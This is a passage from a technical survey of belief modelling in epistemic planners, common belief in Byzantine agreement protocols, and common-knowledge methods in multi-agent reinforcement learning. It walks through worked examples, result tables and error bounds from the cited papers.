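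Step 3 also misses some contradictions because it tests one variable at a time, holding the others at their actual values. Suppose Ada's room is lit only while two switches are both on. She sees that both are on, and then both go off. If only the first were still on, the room would still be dark, so the planner keeps her belief that the first is on. It keeps her belief about the second for the same reason. Ada, sitting in the dark, then believes that both switches are on and that she can see them. This is an exception to Hu's claim that in this model an agent who believes she knows something does know it.

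Step 4 fixes one of the errors in the ternary rules, at least for belief. When Ben holds a card so that only he can see its face, the rules give the wrong result that Ada can't tell whether he sees it. In Ada's justified perspective, the card is present with the value "none", so O_b can return it, and "Ada believes that Ben sees the card" is true.

The search order in step 2 is a design choice. Hu and colleagues mention other options, such as searching forwards first, taking the nearest value or forgetting a value after some time, and say that no design handles every case.

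The assumption that unseen things stay put also fails for anything that moves by itself. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (Hu, Li and Xu, 2026) replaces the lookup with a prediction rule that the modeller chooses for each type of variable. An agent who sees the value 1 and, two moments later, 3 can fill in 2 and expect 4 next. The prediction must agree with everything the agent observed, and it must not change when its own results are added to the observations. In the motivating example, the police lose sight of a thief who has been driving at a steady speed, and expect him at a certain point. The thief works out what they expect and accelerates to 200 km/h, which makes their belief false.

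### The number in the box

Ben looks into the box after someone has lowered the number. Ada and Ben can each always see whether the other is looking, but only a person who is looking sees the number. Hu and colleagues use this example to introduce group beliefs. The table gives the number in the real history and in four others, with a dash for "none".

| Moment | Event | Real number | Ada's history | Ben's history | Ben's history, according to Ada | Ada's history, according to Ben |
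|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | Ada looks | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | Ada steps back | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 3 | The number drops | 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 4 | Ben looks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At moment 4, Ada sees Ben look at the number. She believes it is still 2, so she believes that he sees 2. Ben remembers that Ada looked at the number at moment 1, when he had no value for it. Step 2 finds no earlier value, so it searches forward to moment 4 and finds 1. He therefore believes that Ada believes the number is 1. Each of them wrongly believes that the other agrees.

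Ada and Ben never look at the same time, so they never both know anything about the number at the same moment, and nothing about it is ever common knowledge. But both believe it is below 3, each believes that the other believes this, and so on at every further level. "The number is below 3" is therefore common belief. They have no common belief about its exact value, because Ada believes it is 2 and Ben believes it is 1.

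This result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen things stay the same. Ben has no evidence about the number Ada saw, so his history would be identical if it had been 3 when she looked and had then dropped to 1. He would still believe that "below 3" was common belief, although Ada would believe the number was 3. In a possible-worlds model where both agents allow for secret changes, Ada could not be sure that the number was still below 3 after she stepped back.

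With common knowledge, each member can compute the group's common perspective from what she sees herself, but Ben cannot compute the group's common beliefs from his own history. In that history everyone believes the number is 1, so he believes that "the number is 1" is common belief. By the same reasoning, Ada believes that "the number is 2" is common belief.

### Following whoever looked last

Distributed belief is what a group would believe if its members pooled their information. To compute distributed knowledge, the planner takes the union of what the members see, which cannot contain conflicts because everything they see is true. Beliefs can conflict, and in the union of Ada's and Ben's beliefs the number would be both 2 and 1. Other definitions resolve such conflicts by ranking the agents or the statements.

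Hu and colleagues instead treat the group as one agent who sees whatever any member sees at each moment, and apply the four steps to that agent. In the box example, this agent sees 2 at moment 1 and 1 at moment 4. The group therefore has a distributed belief that the number is 1, because that is the most recent observation.

In a second example, the variables x and y are 1 and 2 at the first moment, 3 and 4 at the second, and 5 and 6 at the third. One agent sees both variables at the first moment, another sees only y at the second, and a third sees only x at the third. Their pooled history ends with x = 5 and y = 4. The value of y is out of date because no agent saw it change to 6.

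When someone joins a group, its distributed knowledge can only grow, but its distributed beliefs can also change. On her own, Ada believes the number is 2, but once Ben joins her, their distributed belief is that it is 1. Hu and colleagues accept this drawback to keep the group's beliefs consistent.

### A set of histories

Common belief cannot be a single state in this model, because no state contains both of the numbers that Ada and Ben believe in. Intersecting their histories, as the planner does with perspectives for common knowledge, would drop the number altogether and lose the fact that both think it is below 3. Hu and colleagues therefore collect histories in a set:

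1. Start with a set that contains only the real history.
2. Apply every member's function to every history in the set. The results form the new set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops changing.

A statement is common belief if it is true at the end of every history in the final set. In the box example, the first round gives Ada's history and Ben's. The second adds only Ben's history according to Ada, because Ada's history according to Ben is the same as Ben's own. The third round adds nothing. The three histories in the final set end with the numbers 2, 1 and 2, so the set represents "1 or 2", which a single partial state cannot do.

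From the first round on, the set can only grow, because each history in it is the result of some member's function, and applying that function again returns the history unchanged. Every value in a history is either "none" or a copy of a value from the real history, so there are finitely many possible histories and the growth must end. Hu and colleagues put the limit at 2^(number of variables × length of the history) rounds. The box example has three variables and five states, so its limit is 2^15, or 32,768 rounds, but the procedure took three.

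The final set corresponds closely to the worlds that chains of links reach in a Kripke model. *Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2025) uses the standard definition, by which a statement is common belief if it is true at every world that a chain of one or more links reaches. Here the histories serve as worlds, and agent i's only link from a history h leads to J_i(h). The real history is usually not in the final set, just as the actual world may be unreachable when beliefs are false. But a Kripke model can represent an agent's uncertainty by linking her to many worlds, while in the planner's set it appears only as gaps within a single history. The set can therefore be small, but it cannot represent one agent's belief that the number is 1 or 2.

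### Which principles hold

Hu and colleagues prove which of the usual principles of belief each operator satisfies. The letters are the standard names of the axioms.

| | Believing what follows from one's beliefs (K) | Having no contradictory beliefs (D) | Believing that one believes it (4) | If one does not believe it, believing that one does not (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
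| Everyone believes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Distributed belief | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Common belief | yes | yes | yes | no |

The box example shows why common belief fails the last principle. The group does not commonly believe that the number is 1, because Ada believes it is 2. But Ben believes that the group does commonly believe it, so the group does not commonly believe that this common belief is absent.

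The principles K, D and 4 do not describe common belief completely. Ågotnes proves that, when individual beliefs satisfy all four principles in the table, common belief in a Kripke model satisfies two more. The first is that a group commonly believes that its common beliefs are true, even when some are false. The second depends on the number of agents. With two agents, suppose that chains of links lead from a starting world to three worlds, one where p is true, one where q is true and one where r is true. Two of the chains must begin with a link for the same agent, so some world reachable from the starting world has chains to at least two of the three. With three agents, the principle needs four worlds.

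Adding both makes the description complete. Herzig had conjectured that the first addition was enough, but Ågotnes refuted this by showing that the second does not follow from it.

Both additions also hold for the planner's sets of histories. For every history in the final set, at least one group member's perspective is that history itself, so whatever is common belief there is true there. Each agent has only one link from any history, so two chains that begin with the same agent pass through the same history.

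The first addition implies that if it is common belief that p is common belief, then p is common belief. Principle 4 gives the reverse, so a planner can replace any stack of common-belief operators for the same group with a single one. Hu and colleagues' planner evaluates the whole stack. For one goal in their tests, going from one operator to four raised the number of common-belief computations from 36 to 1,451 and the running time from 0.13 to 1.36 seconds, although the search was identical.

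### The group-belief tests

Hu and colleagues posted their work on group belief in December 2024 and presented a short version at a workshop at ICAPS 2025, a planning conference. The work is also a chapter of Hu's thesis. A full version does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a main conference.

They tested the planner on the number in the box problem with two agents, and on a version of Grapevine, the two-room problem described earlier, in which four agents can share a secret or lie about it. The table shows some of the goals, and "states" means the number of states the search generated.

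| Goal | States | Average rounds per common-belief computation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box: the group has a distributed belief that the number is below 2 | 26 | – | 0.01 s |
| Box: everyone believes it is below 2 | 141 | – | 0.04 s |
| Box: it is common belief that it is below 2 | 141 | 2.20 | 0.09 s |
| Box: a believes that 2 is common belief, b believes that 1 is | 178 | 1.65 | 0.12 s |
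| Grapevine: the secret is common belief | 36 | 3.03 | 0.13 s |
| Grapevine: b believes it is common belief that the secret is false, while the other three have common belief that it is true | 914 | 3.02 | 5.9 s |
| Grapevine: everyone believes the secret, but it is not common belief | 1,474 | 3.38 | 11.1 s |
| Grapevine: everyone believes that everyone believes it, but it is not common belief | 8,997 | 3.50 | 152 s |

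The number of rounds stayed far below the theoretical limit. Averages ranged from 1.65 to 3.50 across all goals involving common belief, no computation took more than five rounds, and no final set had more than 14 histories. Hu and colleagues explain that, in practice, the members' perspectives on one another differ in only a few ways. However, no test had more than four agents or a plan of more than six steps, so these figures do not show how the sets would grow with longer plans or larger groups.

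In the slowest case, the planner evaluated beliefs 13,350 times at an average of 10.6 milliseconds, which took about 142 of the 152 seconds. Each evaluation is fairly quick, but the planner needs many of them, even to find a six-step plan, because it uses breadth-first search with no estimate of the distance to the goal. Better search methods could reduce the number of states, but Hu and colleagues note that they may have to design new ones, because the value of a state now depends on the history that led to it.

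Under the printed rules, a goal that something *not* be common belief counts as met only if, at some level of nesting, somebody believes the opposite. This is because the rules give common belief the value "unknown" when some member's history has a gap where the secret should be, and the negation of "unknown" is also "unknown". If Ben has never heard the secret, for example, it is not common belief, but the goal does not count as met.

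Hu and colleagues found no existing benchmarks for group belief and wrote these goals themselves. They tested no other planner, so the results show that theirs can solve such problems, but not whether it is faster than one that builds possible worlds.

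## Summaries of shared information in consensus protocols and learning agents

Designers of computer networks and learning agents also have to choose how much each agent should remember and pass on. Memory and communication are limited, so an agent often keeps a summary instead of everything it has observed. Information missing from the summary can make a group act later than it could have or earn less reward.

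### Deciding in the same round

In simultaneous Byzantine agreement, a standard problem in distributed computing, each of n processors starts with a value, here 0 or 1, and at most t of them may fail. They work in synchronized rounds and can send one another messages in every round. The shared rounds remove the uncertainty about timing that would otherwise prevent new common knowledge. All the working processors must decide on the same value in the same round, and some processor must have started with that value. The control units of an aircraft, for example, may have to act together even if some have failed.

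*Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) shows that, for many kinds of failure, processors need common belief to decide together. The argument uses belief because a processor may be faulty without knowing it. A processor believes a statement if it knows that either the statement is true or the processor itself is faulty. The rest of the argument is the same as for the two generals. The working processors only ever decide together, so whenever they decide on 0, it is common belief among them that they are all doing so. They may choose 0 only if some processor started with 0, so it is also common belief among them that some processor did.

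A processor waits until it believes that it is common belief that some processor started with value v, then decides on the smallest such v. Any protocol that follows this rule achieves simultaneous agreement.

How soon the rule allows a decision depends on what the processors tell one another. In a full-information protocol, each processor sends everything it has stored to all the others in every round and stores whatever it receives. No other protocol can decide earlier, but the stored information grows exponentially. If faulty processors can lose both incoming and outgoing messages, the fastest protocol has to solve NP-hard problems, which have no known efficient solution.

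### The best use of a limited exchange

An information exchange specifies what processors store and send, but not when they decide. We compare two decision rules for the same exchange by running both with the same starting values and failures. A rule is an *optimum* if no other correct rule for that exchange ever decides earlier. It is *optimal* if no other correct rule for that exchange sometimes decides earlier and never decides later.

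Van der Meyden proves that, under mild assumptions about failures, the common-belief rule is an optimum if messages carry no information about what processors have done. If messages can reveal that a processor has decided, but not what it decided, the rule is still optimal, though it may not be an optimum.

The counterexample has four processors, of which up to three may fail to send some messages. In round 1, processors 1, 2 and 3 fail to deliver their messages to processor 1. Processor 1 does not receive even its own message, so it knows that all three are faulty. Because it knows that it is faulty, it counts as believing everything, so under the rule it decides at once. In this exchange, a processor that has decided sends only empty messages. Processor 4, the only working processor, therefore learns of no failures and cannot decide in round 3. Under another rule, processor 1 waits and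 reports what it knows, and processor 4 decides in round 3.

### Four exchanges compared

In *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange*, Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues (2025) worked out the earliest possible decisions for several information exchanges when processors fail by crashing. A crashing processor may deliver only some of its last messages, and sends nothing afterwards.

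In FloodSet, which Nancy Lynch described in 1996, each processor sends everyone the set of starting values it has heard of. If all the working processors receive the same messages in some round, their sets become equal and stay equal. This can fail to happen only in a round when a processor crashes. If at most t of the n processors can crash, at least one of the first t + 1 rounds has no crash, so the processors decide after round t + 1. Alpturer and colleagues prove that common belief arises after exactly min(t + 1, n − 1) rounds, which is one round earlier when t = n − 1.

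If processors in this exchange also count the messages missing in each round, only a processor that hears from nobody benefits, because it knows that it is alone and can decide immediately. Remembering the counts from all earlier rounds brings no further gain.

Other exchanges do better by using the number of crashes. Crashes delay a successful round the longest when they happen one per round. If three processors crash in round 1, two of those crashes are wasted, and the group can decide two rounds earlier. Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses used this idea in 1990 to design a protocol that decides as early as any full-information protocol. For each round k, they take the number of crashes that the working processors have distributed knowledge of and subtract k. The largest result is the waste, and the processors decide after min(t + 1, n − 1) rounds minus the waste.

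To calculate this, processors have to send one another sets of crashed processors. In SendWaste, an exchange that Alpturer and colleagues propose, each processor sends a single number in addition to the starting values. It subtracts the round number from the number of messages missing in that round, and keeps the largest result it has calculated or received.

For example, suppose six of ten processors may crash and three do so in round 1. In case A, they crash before sending anything. In case B, each of them reaches all but one of the working processors, and each misses a different one. The table applies the published formulas to both cases.

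| Exchange | What a processor sends | Message size grows with | Case A: decide after round | Case B: decide after round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FloodSet | Starting values it has heard of | – | 7 | 7 |
| Vectorized FloodSet | New starting values and whose they are | n | 5 | 7 |
| SendWaste | Starting values and one number | – | 5 | 6 |
| Dwork and Moses's protocol | Newly discovered crashes, and whether anyone started with 0 | t | 5 | 5 |

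In case B, three processors each notice a different crash in round 1. The group therefore has distributed knowledge of three crashes, and the waste is 3 − 1 = 2, but no single processor knows this. In SendWaste, the estimates of the waste after round 1 are at most 1 − 1 = 0. In round 2 everyone misses three messages, so the estimate rises to 3 − 2 = 1 and the decision comes one round late. Alpturer and colleagues prove that SendWaste is never more than one round behind Dwork and Moses's protocol.

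In Vectorized FloodSet, a missing starting value means that its owner crashed in round 1. A processor that lacks β starting values can decide after m rounds if m > min(t + 1, n − 1) − max(1, β). The paper's introduction instead defines β as the number of messages a processor missed in round 1. That definition cannot be right, because working processors can miss different numbers of messages. In case B, some missed one and others missed none, and in similar cases the numbers could differ enough for processors to decide in different rounds.

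Storing less information never leads the processors to disagree. If common belief about the starting values has not yet arisen in one exchange, it has not arisen in any exchange that stores less, so the only disadvantage of storing less is that the processors may decide later.

Model checking, which tests whether a formula holds throughout a finite model, revealed some of these results before anyone had proved them in general. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used the model checker MCK. For FloodSet with three processors and up to two crashes, they found that the common-belief condition holds before round t + 1. They also refuted the guess that counting messages makes no difference. MCK could then generate the correct decision rule automatically.

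These checks covered only very small networks. With a limit of ten minutes, MCK could check FloodSet for up to six processors and generate a rule for up to five. With message counts, it could do both for up to four. Dwork and Moses's protocol, which stores several sets of processors, exceeded the limit with three. Small cases can suggest a rule, but it still has to be proved by hand for every n.

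### Agents that see one another

Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to collect reward. Agents in a team can often share information during training, but each must later act on its own observations. An agent may then have to ignore something useful that it sees, because acting on it would make the agent less predictable to the others. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) introduced MACKRL, a method that addresses this problem by letting groups coordinate through their common knowledge.

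A group's joint policy assigns a probability to each combination of the members' actions, based on what they commonly know. Each member can work out this common knowledge from its own observations. The members also share a source of random numbers, so they all pick the same combination without communicating, and each takes its own action from it.

In this method, the world consists of entities such as agents, enemies and obstacles. An agent sees an entity either completely or not at all, and always sees itself. Whether an agent sees an entity depends only on the features of the two, such as their positions, and every agent knows the rule. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that if all members of a group see one another, their common knowledge consists of the entities they all see, and that otherwise it is empty.

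One intersection is enough here, whereas computing a common perspective can take many rounds when a member's view of something depends on a variable that an earlier round removed. If all the members see one another, the first intersection keeps all of them and every entity they all see. Whether a member a sees an entity e depends only on a and e, so each member still sees everything that is left and a second round changes nothing. If one member does not see another, nothing is left after the second round, as when Ada stood behind Ben. The proof would fail if walls could block the view, because a's view of e would then depend on a wall that other members might not see.

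Larger groups have less common knowledge, so MACKRL makes its choices at three levels. First, a policy based on the whole team's common knowledge, which is often empty, divides the agents into pairs. Each pair then uses its common knowledge either to choose a joint action or to let each member act on its own observations. The number of possible pairings grows quickly, reaching 10,395 for eleven agents. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that a fixed random selection of pairings performed only modestly worse.

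The first test of MACKRL was a two-agent game in which a coin toss decides which of two reward tables applies. Sometimes both agents see the result and know that both see it. Otherwise each has a separate chance of seeing it. MACKRL generally did better than independent learners and a joint policy that used only common knowledge. It did worse than a central controller that pooled both agents' observations, in effect using their distributed knowledge.

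In the strategy game StarCraft II, teams of three, five and eight units fought equal teams controlled by the game. MACKRL learned faster than QMIX, the best method at the time, and reached a similar win rate. It also beat a method trained the same way but without joint policies. During training, pairs of units learned to act separately in most situations where their common knowledge included few enemies, and jointly when it included more.

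Noisy observations can leave two agents with different beliefs about what they commonly know, and so with different joint policies. If the probabilities these policies assign to any set of actions differ by at most δ, a known method of sampling with shared random numbers limits the chance that the agents choose different joint actions to at most 2δ/(1 + δ). For δ = 0.1, this is about 18 per cent. The experiments used a simpler procedure, and performance fell gradually as the noise increased.

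The later *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024) studies agents with limited vision that can communicate. Two agents can communicate if a chain of agents connects them, each within range of the next. All agents in the chain then follow one coordinated policy based on all their states. Without communication, the agents at the two ends of such a chain would have no common knowledge in MACKRL's setting, because they do not see each other.

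Agents that lose sight of each other have a harder problem. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) describes a deliberately difficult case in which two agents start within view of each other and then separate. They can earn a large reward by meeting again with matching internal settings. Two policies that ignore agents out of view earn 2.70, while the best plan with full information earns 95.66. Memory alone does not solve the problem, because the left agent assumes that the right one has a clear path and chooses setting 1, while the right agent meets an obstacle that the left one has not seen and chooses setting 2.

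### A coordinator who knows what everyone knows

In MACKRL, a pair that chooses a joint action cannot use what only one of its members sees. The common-information approach, which Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis published in 2013, combines shared and private information. It uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the agents know. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that specifies an action for each private observation the agent might have made. For example, the coordinator might tell a rescuer to turn left if she smells smoke and right if she does not.

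The coordinator does not have to exist, because the choice of prescriptions depends only on shared information, so every agent can calculate it and then apply its own prescription. Kao and Subramanian (2021), in *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that using prescriptions loses nothing, because they can express any plan the team could follow. The team's problem becomes that of a single decision-maker with incomplete information.

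The difficulty is the number of prescriptions. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, makes one of two possible observations at each step, and has a private history consisting of its observations and earlier actions. There are 2 possible histories at the first step, 8 at the second and 32 at the third. A prescription assigns an action to each history, so there are 4 prescriptions at the first step, 256 at the second and about 4.3 billion at the third.

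Agents therefore need shorter summaries of their histories. Sometimes a summary loses nothing that matters. For example, in a well-known problem, an agent must find out which of two doors hides a tiger by listening for noises that may mislead it. It only needs to remember how many more times it heard the tiger on the right than on the left. Usually, though, a short summary is only approximately sufficient.

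### A bound on the lost reward

Kao and Subramanian use one summary of each agent's private history and another of the shared history. The agents must be able to update each summary from its previous version and any new information, and each summary must predict rewards and observations almost as well as the full history does.

Let T be the total number of steps, k the number of steps after the current one, and R the largest possible reward in one step. Four numbers measure the errors:

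- ε_p is the reward error of the private summaries. With the private histories replaced by these summaries, the expected reward changes by at most ε_p/4.
- δ_p is their prediction error. The probabilities of the next observations change by a distance of at most δ_p/8.
- ε_c is the reward error of the shared summary, which changes the expected reward by at most ε_c.
- δ_c is its prediction error. The probabilities of the next shared observation change by a distance of at most δ_c/2.

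The best achievable expected reward then exceeds the value that the planner calculates from the summaries by at most

k(k + 1)/2 × (ε_p + T R δ_p) + (k + 1)(ε_p + ε_c) + k T R δ_c.

Suppose there are ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, both reward errors are 0.01, and both prediction errors are 0.001. At the first step, k is 9 and the three terms are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.09. The loss is therefore at most 1.19, compared with a maximum possible total reward of 10.

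Most of this comes from the private summaries. Using them for a single step can lose reward proportional to the time remaining, and these losses add up over all the steps. With a hundred steps and the same errors, the bound is about 556, which is uninformative because the team could earn at most 100. The bound is useful for long tasks only if the summaries are much more accurate.

The bound holds only if the errors stay this small for every possible history, whereas tests of a trained neural network usually measure average error on the histories they include. The bound is on the value the planner calculates, which can differ from the reward the agents get when they carry out the plan. If all four errors are zero, the calculated value equals the best achievable value.

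### Lost reward and missing answers

A bound on lost reward does not show which facts a summary has lost. The agent looking for the tiger loses no reward by forgetting which side the first noise came from. The partial states described earlier have the opposite problem. One can hold almost everything an agent knows and still give a wrong "no" to a question about nested knowledge, and there is no measure of how much that error matters.

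Simultaneous agreement is a special case because processors decide by testing for common belief. A processor that stores too little information to establish common belief has to wait one or more extra rounds before deciding.

Even a small expected loss may be unacceptable for a planner that must guarantee its goal. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a loss of 0.1 lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. In contrast, when the nested perspective functions return "yes", the answer is always correct.

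Goals about knowledge are also hard to express as rewards. In Kao and Subramanian's model, the reward depends only on the state of the world and the agents' actions. A goal such as "Ben must not find out that Ada peeked" can be expressed as a reward only if the state records what Ben has observed.
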